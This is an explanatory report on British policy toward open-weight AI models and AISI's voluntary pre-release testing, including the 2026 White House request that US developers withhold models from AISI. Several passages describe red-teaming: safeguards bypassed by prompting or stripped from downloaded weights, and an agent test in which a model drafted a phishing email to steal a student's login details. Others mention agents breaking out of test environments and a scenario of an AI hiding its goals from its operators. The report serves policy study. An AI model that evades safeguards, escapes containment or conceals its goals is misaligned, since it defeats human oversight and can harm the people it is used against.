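# The United Kingdom's policy on open-weight AI models and its reliance on testing

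## Open weights, and who makes AI policy in Britain

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, for anyone to download. Britain has no law written for such models. Since 2023 its governments have relied on testing: a state research body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), examines the most capable systems and reports to ministers on what those systems can do, while the decision to publish stays with the developer. Pressure on that arrangement has grown. At the start of December 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned a committee of MPs that AI was at the point of tipping into a technology that does significant harm, according to Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

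### Open, open-weight and closed

A model's weights are typically billions of numerical values. In *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, George Balston points out that these weights are a file that is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

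Developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves. Anthropic, an American company, does so with Fable 5. Customers send requests to Anthropic's computers, which run the model and return the answers. OpenAI and Google do the same with their frontier models (the government's term for the most capable general-purpose systems of the day). Because every request passes through the developer, the developer can watch for misuse, repair faults and switch the model off.

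Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. A British firm can download the model and run it on its own machines, or pay one of several hosting companies to run it. Moonshot does not see what the firm is doing in either case.

Strictly, an open-source model comes with not only its weights but also the training code, information about the training data, and a licence that lets others study and rebuild it. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released its OLMo models on something close to those terms, with data and code alongside the weights. Someone who has only the weights can use and change a model but cannot retrace how its developer made it. British officials often blur the distinction between open-source and open-weight models. RUSI cites a warning from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority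 on cyber security, about the spread of "open source and commercially available models", where the NCSC almost certainly meant any model that a criminal could download. AISI is more careful. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the summer of 2026, defines open-weight models as those whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify.

Some writers object to a plain split between open and closed models. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes a continuum instead. A developer can give access to a few users, then to more, and study what happens at each stage before publishing anything. This describes the stages before release well, but it fits the last step less well, because a developer who has published the full weights cannot move back.

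### What publication changes

Once a model's weights are public, people unknown to the developer can run it and retrain it for their own purposes. Most of the case for openness depends on this. AISI's researchers say open weights let an organisation keep its data on its own premises, adapt the model to a narrow task, and build on a version that no supplier can alter or withdraw. Some safety research also needs the weights, including some of AISI's own.

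Most individuals would use a hosting company to run the largest models because the hardware is expensive. RUSI estimates that the hardware for a leading open-weight model of July 2026 would cost roughly £220,000–260,000 to buy, or £31,000–34,000 a month to rent. A university, a mid-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could afford this. Whether a group uses a host matters to the police, because investigators can approach the host, whereas a group running the model on its own machines deals with few outsiders.

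AISI's researchers accept that anyone who holds a model's weights can quickly and cheaply remove the safeguards its developer trained into it. Developers of closed models also run filters outside the model that screen requests and answers, but no rule requires hosts of open-weight models to do the same. Balston reviewed the published documentation of five prominent hosts and found that none described a mandatory filter on every request and answer, though the hosts may run filters they do not document.

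Finally, nobody can recall the copies. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5, and Anthropic could comply because all use of the model ran through its own service. If Moonshot received an equivalent order, it could take down its download page, which AISI thinks can still slow the spread of a model, but every existing copy would go on working.

This last property changes what a test can achieve. If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model a month after launch, the developer can still tighten its safeguards or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, only a test before publication can affect what is released. A later test can still serve as a warning, and AISI's researchers treat the months by which open models trail closed ones as time for network defenders to prepare.

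### Three governments and an abolished department

Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, became Prime Minister in October 2022. In February 2023 he created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which gave technology its own seat in Cabinet. That November he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, grew out of the summit.

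Keir Starmer's Labour government took over in July 2024. Labour's manifesto had promised "binding regulation" on the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, and the government made a similar commitment in the King's Speech, the annual statement of planned laws. It introduced no such legislation, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs. In February 2025 ministers renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. In a written statement published by UK Parliament, they said the institute was concerned with risks that have security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

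Burnham, also Labour, named his first cabinet on 20 July 2026 (Civil Service World, *Louise Haigh given key centre-of-government role as Andy Burnham names cabinet*, 2026). He abolished DSIT almost at once. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) set out on 22 July where the department's work would go. AI strategy, the use of AI in the civil service and AISI all moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. The business department took over science and innovation and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST). Telecoms and online safety went to the culture department, which regained "Digital" in its name.

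Two days later the government announced an AI Taskforce to carry out its AI strategy. Lord Vallance, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, chairs it and reports directly to the Prime Minister. The announcement, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), also placed AISI in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. This is consistent with the earlier document, since the new office contains the core of the Cabinet Office, and the government's entry for the *AI Security Institute* lists it as part of the Cabinet Office. When AISI posted de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 30 November, the foot of the web page still listed DSIT as its parent department, four months after Burnham had abolished DSIT.

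Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, works in both the Prime Minister's office and the business department. He is the first AI minister to attend Cabinet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*. That title slightly overstates his position, because he attends without the rank of a full cabinet minister, as Ball (2026) points out in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*.

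Responsibility for policy on open-weight models is now split across government. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) summarises the letter of 8 September in which ministers set out the division. The centre of government has AISI, the business department has AI growth, investment and infrastructure, and the culture department has cyber security policy. Growth arguments for openness and misuse arguments for restriction therefore go to different parts of government, and ministers conceded that a "small number of policy areas" had still not been assigned. Ball worries that by spreading AI policy across government Burnham may have left nobody able to grasp it. The opposite reading is also possible, since AISI is now closer to the Prime Minister than it was inside DSIT.

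### What each body can do

Ministers can introduce bills, make regulations where an existing Act allows it, spend money and negotiate abroad. In a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the minister committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological security and one to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The statement followed a summer in which AI agents had broken out of test environments. A minister could not forbid a company from publishing weights, though, without an Act of Parliament that grants the power.

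AISI tests models before and after release, researches safeguards and advises ministers. It employs more than a hundred technical experts. It is not a regulator, and its early access to new models depends on developers' goodwill. That goodwill looked uncertain in September 2026, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that two of the largest developers would not submit their latest models. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress while treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

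The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the competition regulator, works independently of ministers. It can study a market, investigate firms that abuse their position, and block mergers. Open weights matter to the CMA because a free, downloadable model gives smaller firms an alternative to buying from a few large developers. AISI's researchers credit open-weight systems with reducing market concentration. The CMA's remit is competition and consumer protection, so it does not cover the dangers of a model's abilities.

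Select committees of the Commons and the Lords examine what the government does. They call witnesses, publish evidence and make recommendations, to which ministers by convention reply in writing, but they cannot make ministers agree. The end of DSIT shows the extent of their power. In August 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee on science and technology, complained that press reports about the fate of DSIT's teams remained unconfirmed, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026). The reorganisation went ahead, and ministers explained it in a letter to her committee dated 8 September. The committee published the letter the next day and on 15 September questioned six outside witnesses, including the president of the Royal Society; the papers are in the Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026).

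### A scale of authority

These bodies produce documents that vary greatly in how binding they are, but a newspaper may report any of them as what the UK wants. The table ranks them from most to least binding.

| Kind of document | What it is | Effect on a model developer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law in force | An Act of Parliament, or regulations under one | The developer must obey | Crime and Policing Act 2026 |
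| Bill | A draft law before Parliament | None until it becomes an Act | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as of September 2026 |
| Government proposal | A consultation, white paper or formal commitment to legislate | None, but it announces an intended rule | The 2024 King's Speech commitment on the most powerful models |
| Ministerial statement | A speech, written statement, press release or answer to MPs | None | Narayan's written statement of 7 September 2026 |
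| Committee recommendation | Advice to government from MPs or peers | None; ministers may refuse it | The 2024 Lords committee report on large language models |
| Agency research | Tests, papers and advice from a body such as AISI | None | AISI's comparison of open and closed models on cyberattacks |

Some documents need care to classify. The Crime and Policing Act is in force and lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content. According to Rough, they had not used the power by October 2026, so no rule under it yet bound anyone. A party's manifesto promise has no place on the scale until a government adopts it, as Starmer's government did in the King's Speech. A CMA market study counts as agency research, but a CMA order has legal force.

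The minister Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London in October, that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", which does not commit it to any particular bill. He also said that Britain cannot act as an island because increasingly capable models are distributed openly, and gave this as a reason to work through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027.

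The opposite mistake is to treat research as policy. AISI's researchers list withholding the weights of high-risk systems as one way to manage the risks of open-weight models. The option appears in a technical survey of what developers might do, and no minister put it forward, but quoted alone it could be mistaken for a British proposal to restrict release. Research can still develop into policy. AISI's directors wrote to Burnham at the end of November 2026, and Barker reported that, after receiving the letter, Burnham committed himself to pushing for major safeguards before the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. The letter is agency advice and the commitment is a ministerial statement; neither would become a proposal for law without a consultation or a bill.

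## Frontier risk and open release in the government's 2023 papers

British officials settled most of their vocabulary for powerful AI in a set of papers that Sunak's government published in October 2023, before the Bletchley Park summit. They discussed open release in every paper, listed its benefits and dangers, and proposed no rule against it. They also centred the papers on the term "frontier AI", which fits openly published models poorly.

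### What counts as frontier AI

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do many different kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The later papers repeat this wording.

By this definition, a model that ranks with the best counts as frontier AI whether its developer sells access to it or publishes the weights. But a model's rank changes as others improve. Suppose a company launches a closed model in January that counts as frontier AI and can guide a novice through a serious cyberattack. In December, another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The best closed models have improved by then, so the December model never counts as frontier AI, even though nobody can withdraw it.

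The UK government's *Frontier AI*, the main discussion paper for the summit, makes this exclusion explicit in a diagram that puts "sub-frontier foundation models" out of the summit's scope. (A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks.) Narrow systems, which do one kind of job, are in scope if they have dangerous capabilities, as a model for bioengineering might. Officials therefore judged general models by how advanced they were relative to other models, rather than by the capabilities test they used for narrow ones.

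This has a reasonable defence. New dangers should show up first in the strongest models, which few companies build, and by the time an open model reaches a given level, testers have already seen what a closed model can do there. But the closed model's developer could filter requests and ban users, and those protections do not carry over to an open model of the same ability.

"Match" is also hard to apply, because officials did not name a test on which a model must match the leading ones. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence, noted in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) that experts disagree about how to measure progress in AI. The paper also suggests that future systems would need better memory, planning and accuracy to "fully meet the definition", which makes little sense if the most advanced models of the day meet it by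 being the most advanced.

GO-Science named Meta as a likely builder of frontier models, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta was then publishing the weights of its Llama models. It was also one of six companies that published safety policies before the summit, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

### The white paper

In a March 2023 white paper on AI regulation, the UK government chose to regulate the context in which AI is used instead of the technology itself, because the same foundation model can be harmless in one use and risky in another. Existing regulators would apply a common set of principles within their own fields.

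Under a regime based on context of use, a hospital that runs a downloaded model answers to the same health regulators as one that buys access to a closed model. But the regime barely applies to a company that only publishes weights, because that company has not deployed anything in a hospital or a bank. Officials heard from people who release models this way during the consultation on the white paper, which included a roundtable on the regulatory challenges facing the open-source community, according to the UK government.

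### The October papers

In its October discussion paper, the government turned its attention to the models themselves and compared open release with access through an application programming interface (API), the usual route to a closed model. Officials said that open release is permanent, whereas a developer can monitor API access and withdraw it. They noted that users can fine-tune an open model (train it further on a small amount of new data) to add abilities as well as to remove safeguards. They also said that open release is "essential for innovation" and for wider research on safety.

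The government's 2023 papers recognised that API access also carries risks. Some of a closed model's ability can be copied through its answers. Researchers had used responses from GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model, to train an open model called Alpaca, which lacked the same safety features. An API may also be easier for an unskilled criminal to use, because sending a request takes no hardware or technical knowledge. However, officials expected that private use of an open model would probably go undetected.

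According to the paper, better prompts, added tools and fine-tuning can all raise a model's abilities at a small fraction of the original training cost, so many people could improve a frontier model if they had easy access to it. A test before an open release therefore doesn't measure the abilities that others may add afterwards.

Another October paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, drew partly on intelligence assessments. It forecast that open models would "almost certainly" improve (95–100% on the paper's probability scale) but were "highly unlikely" (10–20%) to overtake the leading commercial models by 2025. The forecast held, as closed models kept their lead. But it left the security question mostly open, because a criminal needs only a model good enough for the job. The same paragraph warned that open models spread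 access, especially where effective safeguards are missing. The paper assigned no probability to an open model reaching any particular dangerous ability.

GO-Science discussed the trade-offs in most detail in Annex A, for which it consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. It called open models "a qualitatively different challenge". It said they give malicious users more opportunity and greatly increase the number of people any regulation would have to reach, but also let a larger community look for biases and faults and let users adapt a model to their own needs.

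On this account, a world with only a few closed models has its own dangers. One undetected bias or method of attack could spread through every product built on the same model, and the market could become concentrated. Most of the experts doubted that open models would catch up with the leading laboratories, because of the cost of computing power, data and skilled staff. GO-Science also recorded the caveats that Meta could afford to compete and that a cheaper training method could make it easier for open models to catch up.

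### Five futures for 2030

Annex A also sketched five scenarios for 2030. GO-Science developed them more fully in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which the government did not publish until April 2025. The scenarios are tools for testing policies, not forecasts, and GO-Science left out any new action by the British government so that officials could try their own ideas against each one.

In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", the scenario most concerned with open release, the large laboratories spend the 2020s adding computing power while open-source developers work out how to combine smaller systems and software tools. Some well-known researchers, worried about how much power a few companies hold, leave the laboratories to join the open-source developers, who release highly autonomous agents in the late 2020s. Scientists use the agents to make rapid discoveries, but attacks on infrastructure become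 more frequent and severe, and by 2030 intelligence services learn of terrorist groups trying to develop biological weapons. GO-Science listed the difficulty of holding open-source developers to account across borders as one of the problems for policymakers.

GO-Science scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on five measures. Three of them matter here.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety |
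|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Every scenario with wide access has poor safety, and every one with narrow access has good safety. This pattern comes from how GO-Science chose the scenarios and is not a finding that openness causes harm. GO-Science combined the extremes of five uncertainties in 32 ways and discarded the implausible combinations to reach 13, and experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. A policymaker who used only these scenarios would never have to consider a future in which powerful models are both widely available and safe.

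The study did not recommend restricting access. It left policymakers to decide whether the benefits of openness, namely faster innovation, wider scrutiny and a less concentrated market, were worth the risk of letting anyone adapt a powerful model. It also noted that if highly capable open models appeared, effective laws might have to cover anyone who develops or uses them, not just their original creators.

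GO-Science's update, *AI Scenarios 2030*, produced with AISI and DSIT in June 2026, does not fit the pattern in the table. In "Take-Off", the most dangerous of the new scenarios, access scores 2 and security scores 1. Leading developers have stopped publishing weights, and the severe threat comes from a closed American system that hides its goals from the people running it.

The open-model scenario has changed too. In "Open Frontier", progress in the most advanced models slows and open models close most of the gap without a sudden open-source breakthrough. Businesses move to open models because they are cheaper. Britain and similar countries depend less on the United States, but attackers generally outpace defenders and Chinese systems become the standard in much of the world. GO-Science also included sub-frontier general models, which the summit's organisers had left out of scope, in the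 parts of the study on security and adoption.

### Nine practices, tried on an open developer

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published on 27 October, was the last of the October papers and came closest to practical advice. Before the summit, the government had asked leading AI companies to describe their policies in nine areas of safety, and the paper sets out what good practice in those areas might look like. Officials described it as a menu for a very small number of companies and stated that it was not policy that anyone had to carry out.

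Officials treated publishing a model's weights as the final stage of deployment, after further training, internal use and public release through an API. They called this stage "irreversible deployment" and gave open-sourcing as the example. They advised companies to deploy a model in small or reversible ways first. They wrote that some models might pose extra risks as open source even after a company had tried to reduce those risks, though the benefits to researchers could sometimes outweigh them.

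"Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety" mainly addresses companies that keep control of their models. The table applies each of its nine areas to a developer that intends to publish model weights.

| Area | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Works fully; the developer can still decline to publish | The developer cannot pause or withdraw the model |
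| Evaluations and red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | Works, if testers can retrain the model | Anyone can test, but a result cannot change existing copies |
| Reporting and information sharing | Works fully | The developer has little information on use to report |
| Security of weights | Essential | No purpose for the published model |
| Reporting of vulnerabilities | The developer can fix what it finds | A fix reaches only users who choose the new version |
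| Marking AI-generated content | The developer can build in a marking method | Users can usually switch it off or remove it |
| Research on risks | Unaffected | Easier, since outsiders have the model |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | The developer can train the model to refuse | Mostly unavailable |
| Controls on training data | Works fully | The effect stays in the copies, though users can add data |

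Capability thresholds need the most adjustment for open release. A company using them states in advance which test results would make a model too risky to deploy and which protective measures would reduce the risk enough, then assesses the risk that remains. A closed developer can count its filters, monitoring and power to ban users as protective measures, but an open developer can count only safeguards that are built into the model file and resist removal. Trained-in refusals can be removed, so a sound threshold for an open release has to apply to the model with its safeguards stripped out.

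The paper's advice on testing supports this reading. Officials recommended giving outside testers a version of the model without safety measures and a secure way to fine-tune it, since testers otherwise "cannot fully assess risks associated with widespread model distribution". That advice suits an open release better than a closed one, because users of an open model will also fine-tune it and run it without safety measures.

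A company that plans to release a model's weights still has reason to secure them during testing, because a theft would take away its control over whether they are released. The company may decide after testing not to publish the model, or it may publish one model and keep a stronger one private.

Monitoring for misuse mostly fails with open-weight models. Officials restricted that part of the 2023 paper to models behind an API and acknowledged that many of its methods are not available to open developers. They listed filters on requests and answers, limits on suspicious users, identity checks and rapid withdrawal, all of which depend on users reaching the model through the developer. An open developer can try to enforce its licence, but a licence does little to restrain someone who already intends to commit a crime. Hosting companies could apply some of these measures, but the paper addressed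 only developers.

A developer that plans to release a model's weights can still tell the government, before training, how much computing power it will use and why it thinks the risk is acceptable. At release, it can publish test results from before and after it added safeguards. Reporting actual misuse is harder, because the developer has no better way than anyone else to learn of an attack.

The reporting section also warns that detailed public accounts of how a company made its model could make similar models easier to produce, which may be harmful if the model has dangerous abilities. Officials therefore advised companies to think carefully before publishing such details. This advice conflicts with open source in the strict sense, where a developer publishes its code and data information along with its weights.

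In the section on research, officials suggested that a company expecting a serious harm should have defensive tools ready by the time of release, and delay the release if necessary. This recommendation is arguably most valuable to open developers. A closed developer that releases before those tools are ready can restrict access while others prepare defences, but an open developer controls the schedule only until publication.

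### Bletchley and the statement on openness

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union. The declaration used nearly the same definition of frontier AI and placed a particularly strong responsibility for safety on the developers of the most powerful systems. It did not mention open-source or open-weight models, but the subject came up in the discussions. According to the published summary of one roundtable, nobody could withdraw a dangerous model once it was open.

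Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on AI safety and openness the day before the summit opened. Its signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Andrew Ng. They accepted that people can abuse open models but argued that the same is true of closed ones, and that public access and scrutiny tend to make technology safer. They also warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. Some critics went further and charged that the focus on frontier risk itself served the largest firms.

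In September 2023, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, argued that some highly capable models might soon be too risky to open-source. For the riskiest models, they thought developers could secure many of the benefits in other ways, such as releasing in stages or giving researchers special access. They did not object to open-source AI in general. Officials thanked the centre, among other contributors, in *Emerging processes*.

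Both sides could appeal to the history of software, where open code lets outsiders find and repair faults. The comparison holds for only some faults in AI models. If a downloaded model gives biased or wrong answers, the person running it suffers and has good reason to install a better version. If the model can help plan an attack, the harm falls on other people, and the attacker will keep the old version even if outsiders find the fault and release a fix. The signatories therefore had the stronger argument on reliability and bias, and their critics had the stronger one on deliberate misuse.

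### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley also agreed to commission a scientific review of AI risks, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and supported by a British secretariat. In their response to the consultation on the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, UK ministers credited the October papers with laying the groundwork for this agreement. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025. Its secretariat thanked companies on both sides of the debate over open release for their comments, including Meta, Hugging Face and the Chinese developer Zhipu, as well as Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

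That edition gave open-weight models their own section and framed the question as one of marginal risk, which is the danger an open release adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. This corrects a weakness in the 2023 papers, which often listed dangers of open models without a baseline. But assessors could approve a series of releases that each add only a little to what is already available, even though together they add a lot.

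AISI published the second edition of the International AI Safety Report in February 2026, with support from more than 30 countries. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* highlighted the report's growing concern over deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks. Bengio and his colleagues acknowledged that open-weight models have large benefits for research and business, especially for people with few resources. But they also noted that these models cannot be recalled, that their safeguards are easy to remove, and that they can be used where nobody is monitoring.

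British officials had named all of these in October 2023, but the models had changed a lot since then. In 2023 GO-Science's experts mostly expected open models to stay well behind the frontier. By July 2025, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were advanced general-purpose systems less than a year old.

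## Testing without the power to stop a release

In the October 2023 papers, officials advised developers to let outsiders test their models before release. Within a week the government had set up AISI to do this testing. Since then, British policy on powerful models has had four steps: a developer makes a model available, AISI tests it, AISI reports what it found, and someone decides how to respond.

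British law does not require any of these steps. The developer chooses whether to hand over a model, and AISI has no legal power to demand one without new legislation (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). AISI chooses which models to test, how to test them and how much of the results to publish. The developer then decides whether to delay the launch, strengthen the safeguards or go ahead as planned, and ministers can only try to persuade the company.

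### What the government set up

Sunak launched AISI on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit. It turned the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months recruiting, into a permanent body, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set its mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute was to test advanced systems, do safety research, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public.

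Officials wanted a state tester because few organisations were testing the most advanced models, most testing happened inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. A government body would be free of commercial pressure. It could also run national security tests, such as checking whether a model helps with weapons. These tests require secret knowledge that private testers do not have.

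According to the same document, AISI "is not a regulator", would not label any system safe, and would take no responsibility for release decisions. Officials conceded that tests might miss the limits of a model's abilities or fail to establish that its safeguards worked. They expected testing to help companies and governments make better-informed decisions and to give early warning of the worst risks.

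Information sharing was also voluntary. The UK government suggested that AISI might help set up a process for companies to disclose information about their systems to the bodies responsible for public safety. It compared some of these ideas to established practice in cyber security, nuclear power and food safety. The comparison omits that, unlike AISI, nuclear and food inspectors have legal powers to enter a site and shut it down.

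AISI's founding document said the institute would consider open-source systems as well as those behind access controls, and its list of possible research projects included methods for "responsible open-source innovation".

### How AISI chooses and tests models

AISI had about two dozen researchers when it published its approach to evaluations in February 2024, and could not test every model. The AI Safety Institute (2024) said it chose models by estimating how likely each was to have harmful abilities, based on the computing power used in training and how accessible the model was likely to be. Accessibility should raise an open-weight model's priority, since more people will be able to use it without supervision. But if its developer found a way to train it with less computing power, the model could look less risky than it is and be given a lower priority. The institute described both measures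 as proxies that it hoped to replace with something more rigorous.

The February paper also narrowed AISI's work on misuse to chemical and biological capabilities and cyberattacks. Three months earlier, the founding document had listed persuasion, disinformation and weapons acquisition among the abilities that might help a malicious user. AISI would also study effects on society, systems that act with little supervision, and the strength of safeguards.

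It planned to use four types of test, and its work around the Bletchley summit gives an example of each:

- Automated assessments put a fixed set of questions to many models. AISI's researchers used 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. These tests are cheap and shallow, and mainly show experts where to look next.
- In red teaming, specialists spend time with a model and try to break its safeguards. Working with the British company Faculty AI, AISI found that basic prompting got past a model's safeguards immediately, and that more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.
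- Human uplift studies ask whether people do better at a harmful task with the model than with existing tools such as a search engine. In many cases AISI found that the two gave roughly the same information. Sometimes the model could also coach a user through a problem, which a search engine cannot do, but it was wrong often enough that it might set a novice back.
- Agent evaluations give a model tools and a goal. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, told one to steal a student's login details. The agent researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but did not manage to finish setting up an account to send it from.

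AISI described this early work as demonstrations for a broad audience, not robust research. In a study with the security firm Trail of Bits, for example, experts judged how well models performed at each stage of a cyberattack. Nobody measured how well people did without a model, so the study could not show how much difference the model made.

Some types of test reveal more than others about an open release. If testers break a closed model's safeguards in two hours, the developer can repair them before launch and keep repairing them afterwards. The same finding matters much less for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards anyway. Uplift studies are more useful because they measure something close to marginal risk, though for an open model the result is only a minimum, since users can keep improving the model.

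AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that developers cannot tune their models to the tests. It publishes selected results and Inspect, the software on which it runs many of its tests, and it gives developers feedback without guaranteeing that it is accurate. These practices are sensible for a research body that wants reliable measurements, but they would be a poor basis for a legal decision. If the state forbade a company to release a model, the company would expect to see the standard it had failed and to challenge the result.

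### Access by agreement

The voluntary arrangement dates from the second day of the Bletchley summit. Eleven countries and the leading AI companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to an update that the AI Security Institute published in May 2024. The agreement therefore included at least one developer of open-weight models, Meta. The update named no Chinese company.

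Under this arrangement, Anthropic gave AISI a preview of Mythos, a closed model with strong hacking abilities, in April 2026. AISI tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

It is hard to say what a decision-maker should do with that result. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate is 30%, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. On the other hand, a model that can finish a simulated attack may not be able to break into a real company that is defending itself. Neither the founding document nor the February 2024 paper sets a score at which a model becomes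 too dangerous to release, so nobody had decided beforehand whether three in ten was too many. Anthropic formed Project Glasswing, a group of approved partners, around the model. AISI could inform a choice like that but had no power to require it.

In June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for organisations it had vetted. Quartz reported that, according to Anthropic, the US government, AISI and other testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the models before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak (a single method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards). Days later, an American order made Anthropic suspend access. AISI had helped test the models, but the US government decided whether people could use them.

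### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

By July, the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026). On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a version with relaxed safeguards for approved partners only. AISI did not get to test it first, which had not happened before with an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

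British officials feared that more American companies would turn protectionist, though the government avoided criticising Anthropic in public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so the Mythos decision may have been an exception.

That reading became harder to defend within weeks. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Kelly traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cyber security. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the request was meant to ensure that American systems were secure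 before the companies shared the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, unless American agencies had already finished with the model. It is also unclear how binding the request was. Butcher (2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*) wrote that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, while the other reports describe a request.

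On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position after lobbying by Narayan. American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption had lasted 17 days from the first report. Neither country's laws on model testing changed during that time. AISI lost its access because the US government made an informal request to two companies, and regained it when that government changed its position.

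People drew different lessons from the September events. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more capacity than its American counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, thought more such cases would follow because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than another two years "unserious". The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Others took up this demand that autumn in the wider argument over irreversible release.

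The restoration of access in October is evidence against the strongest version of McBride's prediction, but it does not show that access is secure, because the White House backed down from its own request and could make it again before the next launch.

### The same test before and after release

Suppose an American company gives AISI a closed model three weeks before launch. AISI's staff find that the model completes a simulated network attack in some attempts, and they tell the company. The company might add a filter that blocks hacking requests, sell the model only to customers it has vetted, or postpone the launch. It might also decide the risk is acceptable and do nothing.

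Suppose that a Chinese company posts the weights of an equally capable model. AISI's staff can download the file that day, remove the safeguards and run the same attack without asking anyone. If the tests take two weeks, they will learn what they would have learned about the closed model, but thousands of other people may have the file by then.

| | Closed model, tested before launch | Open-weight model, downloaded on release day |
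|---|---|---|
| How AISI gets the model | The developer agrees to give access | AISI downloads the file |
| What AISI can examine | Whatever version the developer provides | The whole model, which AISI can also retrain |
| Who can prevent the test | The developer, or a government that leans on it | In practice, nobody |
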